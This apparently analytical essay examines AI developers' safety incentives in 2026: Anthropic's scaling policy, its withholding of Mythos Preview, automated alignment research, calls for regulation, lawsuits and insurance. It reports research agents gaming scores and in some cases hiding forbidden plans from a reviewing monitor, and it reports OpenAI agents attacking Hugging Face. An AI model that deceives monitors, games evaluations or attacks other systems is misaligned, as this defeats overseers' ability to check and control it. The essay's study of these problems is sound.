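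In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can replace or greatly speed up large teams of leading researchers. It will delay if it clearly has such a model and no competitor will have one soon, and will stop if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts the most danger. For that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

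The policy led Anthropic to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it turned on in May 2025. Anthropic says the safeguards at this level came at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require some developers to publish one. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, though most risk management remained voluntary. Anthropic kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable, but changed it before the expensive ones were required. Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, but came to think that openly admitting this was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

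### Holding back a model

In April 2026, about six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model found thousands of serious flaws in a month of tests, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. About 99 per cent of the flaws still needed repair when Anthropic announced the model.

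Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations access to the model so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar one. It covered their use with $100 million in credits and donated another $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. Kahn reported that Anthropic had told investors it might earn $26 billion in 2026, so the credits were small by comparison. They also cost Anthropic less than their face value because they were for its own product. The sales it gave up cost it more, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

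Anthropic's restraint had elements of a publicity stunt, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. As long as Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals, Anthropic had little to lose by waiting, and it could build interest in the model while avoiding blame for a wave of hacking. OpenAI similarly withheld GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. Anthropic may also have been concerned about the danger, and its restraint would have protected people whatever the motive. But this explanation suggests that we should not expect the same restraint from a company that is behind. In June, only about two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters against hacking.

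The restraint also addressed only misuse by customers, not the risk that the model would misbehave inside Anthropic, where staff kept using it.

OpenAI's record looks similar. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That July it postponed a model with freely downloadable weights, saying it needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. It released the model in August, less than a month later. The delay was sensible, but OpenAI lost few sales by waiting because it was going to give the model away.

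### Alignment research by AI

A company might spend more on alignment if the research cost less, and the models it sells are beginning to make some of it very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, which all five agents could see.

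The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 40 per cent of cases before training and 88 per cent afterwards, the method closed 80 per cent of the gap to complete honesty (0.48/0.60). Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and one of the tests was hidden from them.

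The best method reduced all ten faults, and the leading methods also outperformed the untrained model on the hidden tests. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the gains were uneven. The agents closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking and 82 per cent for deception, but only 39 per cent for concealing uncertainty and 26 per cent for sycophancy. The later version's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

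Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had published on the fault they addressed and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could keep improving their methods while the researchers had one attempt, and because the agents' result is the best of about 150. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computers used for training, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

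In another trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. This gives some support to Carl Shulman's argument that people would use fairly well aligned AI to make better aligned AI. But Anthropic's own training must address far more than these ten faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

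Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. None of the winning methods came from cheating, though an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have got further.

All of this depends on having a quick test. Some faults might show up only after an agent has worked for two days, in which case each of the five agents would complete one attempt in 48 hours, compared with about 30 in the experiment. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, has the same limit. Its nine agents recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap on a training problem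 for about $18,000, but the problem came with a numerical score.

### Judging research that has no score

Much of alignment research has no such score. Nobody can yet measure whether a plan for controlling much stronger models would work, so researchers have to judge which plans are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. From the judgments the researchers were most confident about, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better.

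The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. The other models' results were all consistent with guessing, and the lowest was about 41 per cent. These models included Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5, so newer models were not clearly better.

The test itself may partly explain this result. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, so even experts find these judgments hard. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to give a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will matter. But a model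 that is near chance at choosing between proposals cannot yet take over that part of a research leader's job.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues think misplaced confidence is the greater danger. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that automated research could persuade developers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. If the agents make mistakes that people are bad at noticing, more research could produce a longer and more convincing argument for the wrong conclusion. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact and calls for better tools for inspecting what the agents did.

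Commercial AI has so far sped up alignment research mainly where success is easy to measure, including on faults that customers don't complain about. No buyer asked for less power-seeking in a small open model, but once researchers had written tests for it, agents could work on it for a few dollars an hour. Akash's worry that nobody would pay for research on hidden faults is weaker if the research costs so little. Finding the faults and building tests that a model cannot recognise are now the expensive parts, and companies still have little commercial reason to pay for them.

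### Asking for limits

In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking governments to slow them down. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

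In November, Amodei proposed legal requirements for AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

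These requests make sense if each company wants to slow down but expects to fall behind if it does so alone. They would be hard to understand if customers were already forcing companies to be careful enough. Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause because it expected to fall behind if it slowed down alone. Williams and Freund had argued in March that a company with this view ought to push harder for regulation, and Amodei's proposals do that.

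David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has a different explanation. Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in 2025, accusing it of exaggerating threats to win support for rules it was best placed to follow.

This charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. If assessments and outside tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion and 20% from one with $100 million. The waiting period, however, would mainly affect the company with the strongest model, which has the most to gain from using that model to build the next one, and would give its rivals time to catch up. In November that company was probably Anthropic. A company interested only in protecting its position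 would have had little reason to propose the waiting period.

Companies may have other motives for asking for a law. Asking is good publicity, and it lets a company share the blame if something goes wrong. It also doesn't restrict the company until the law passes, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month as Amodei's proposals. These motives don't explain the employees' letter as well, though many of the signers presumably own shares in their companies. The signers could also be wrong about the danger. The requests are good evidence that many insiders do not trust market pressure to be enough, but weaker evidence that they are right.

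### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can give companies a financial reason to invest in safety even when customers don't. In a case unrelated to alignment, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirated libraries. Kahn reports that the company might have gone bankrupt if it had lost in court. The settlement was 15 times the value of the credits Anthropic later gave away with Mythos Preview, so a similar legal threat over safety could justify a lot of spending on prevention.

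Two lawsuits from November 2026 could create such a threat. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR's investigators have established that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen it and whether its precautions fell short of what the law requires.

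Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. Their claim is much broader and does not depend on one company's mistake. As evidence, they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If using these warnings as evidence works, lawyers may advise companies to say less about the risks they see. That would undermine the Risk Reports that Anthropic offered in place of its promise to pause.

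Insurance could turn the distant possibility of a lawsuit into a yearly cost. An insurer that charged careless developers more would give them a reason to improve before anything went wrong. But insurers need to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, and they have little information for doing this with AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

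Some insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to sell cover for AI errors through a company called Armilla. A policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. An insurer can price that risk because the buyer can measure it. The risk that one agent in a million will break into another company is much harder to price. If a policy excludes that risk, the developer pays the same premium whether or not it has fixed the fault.
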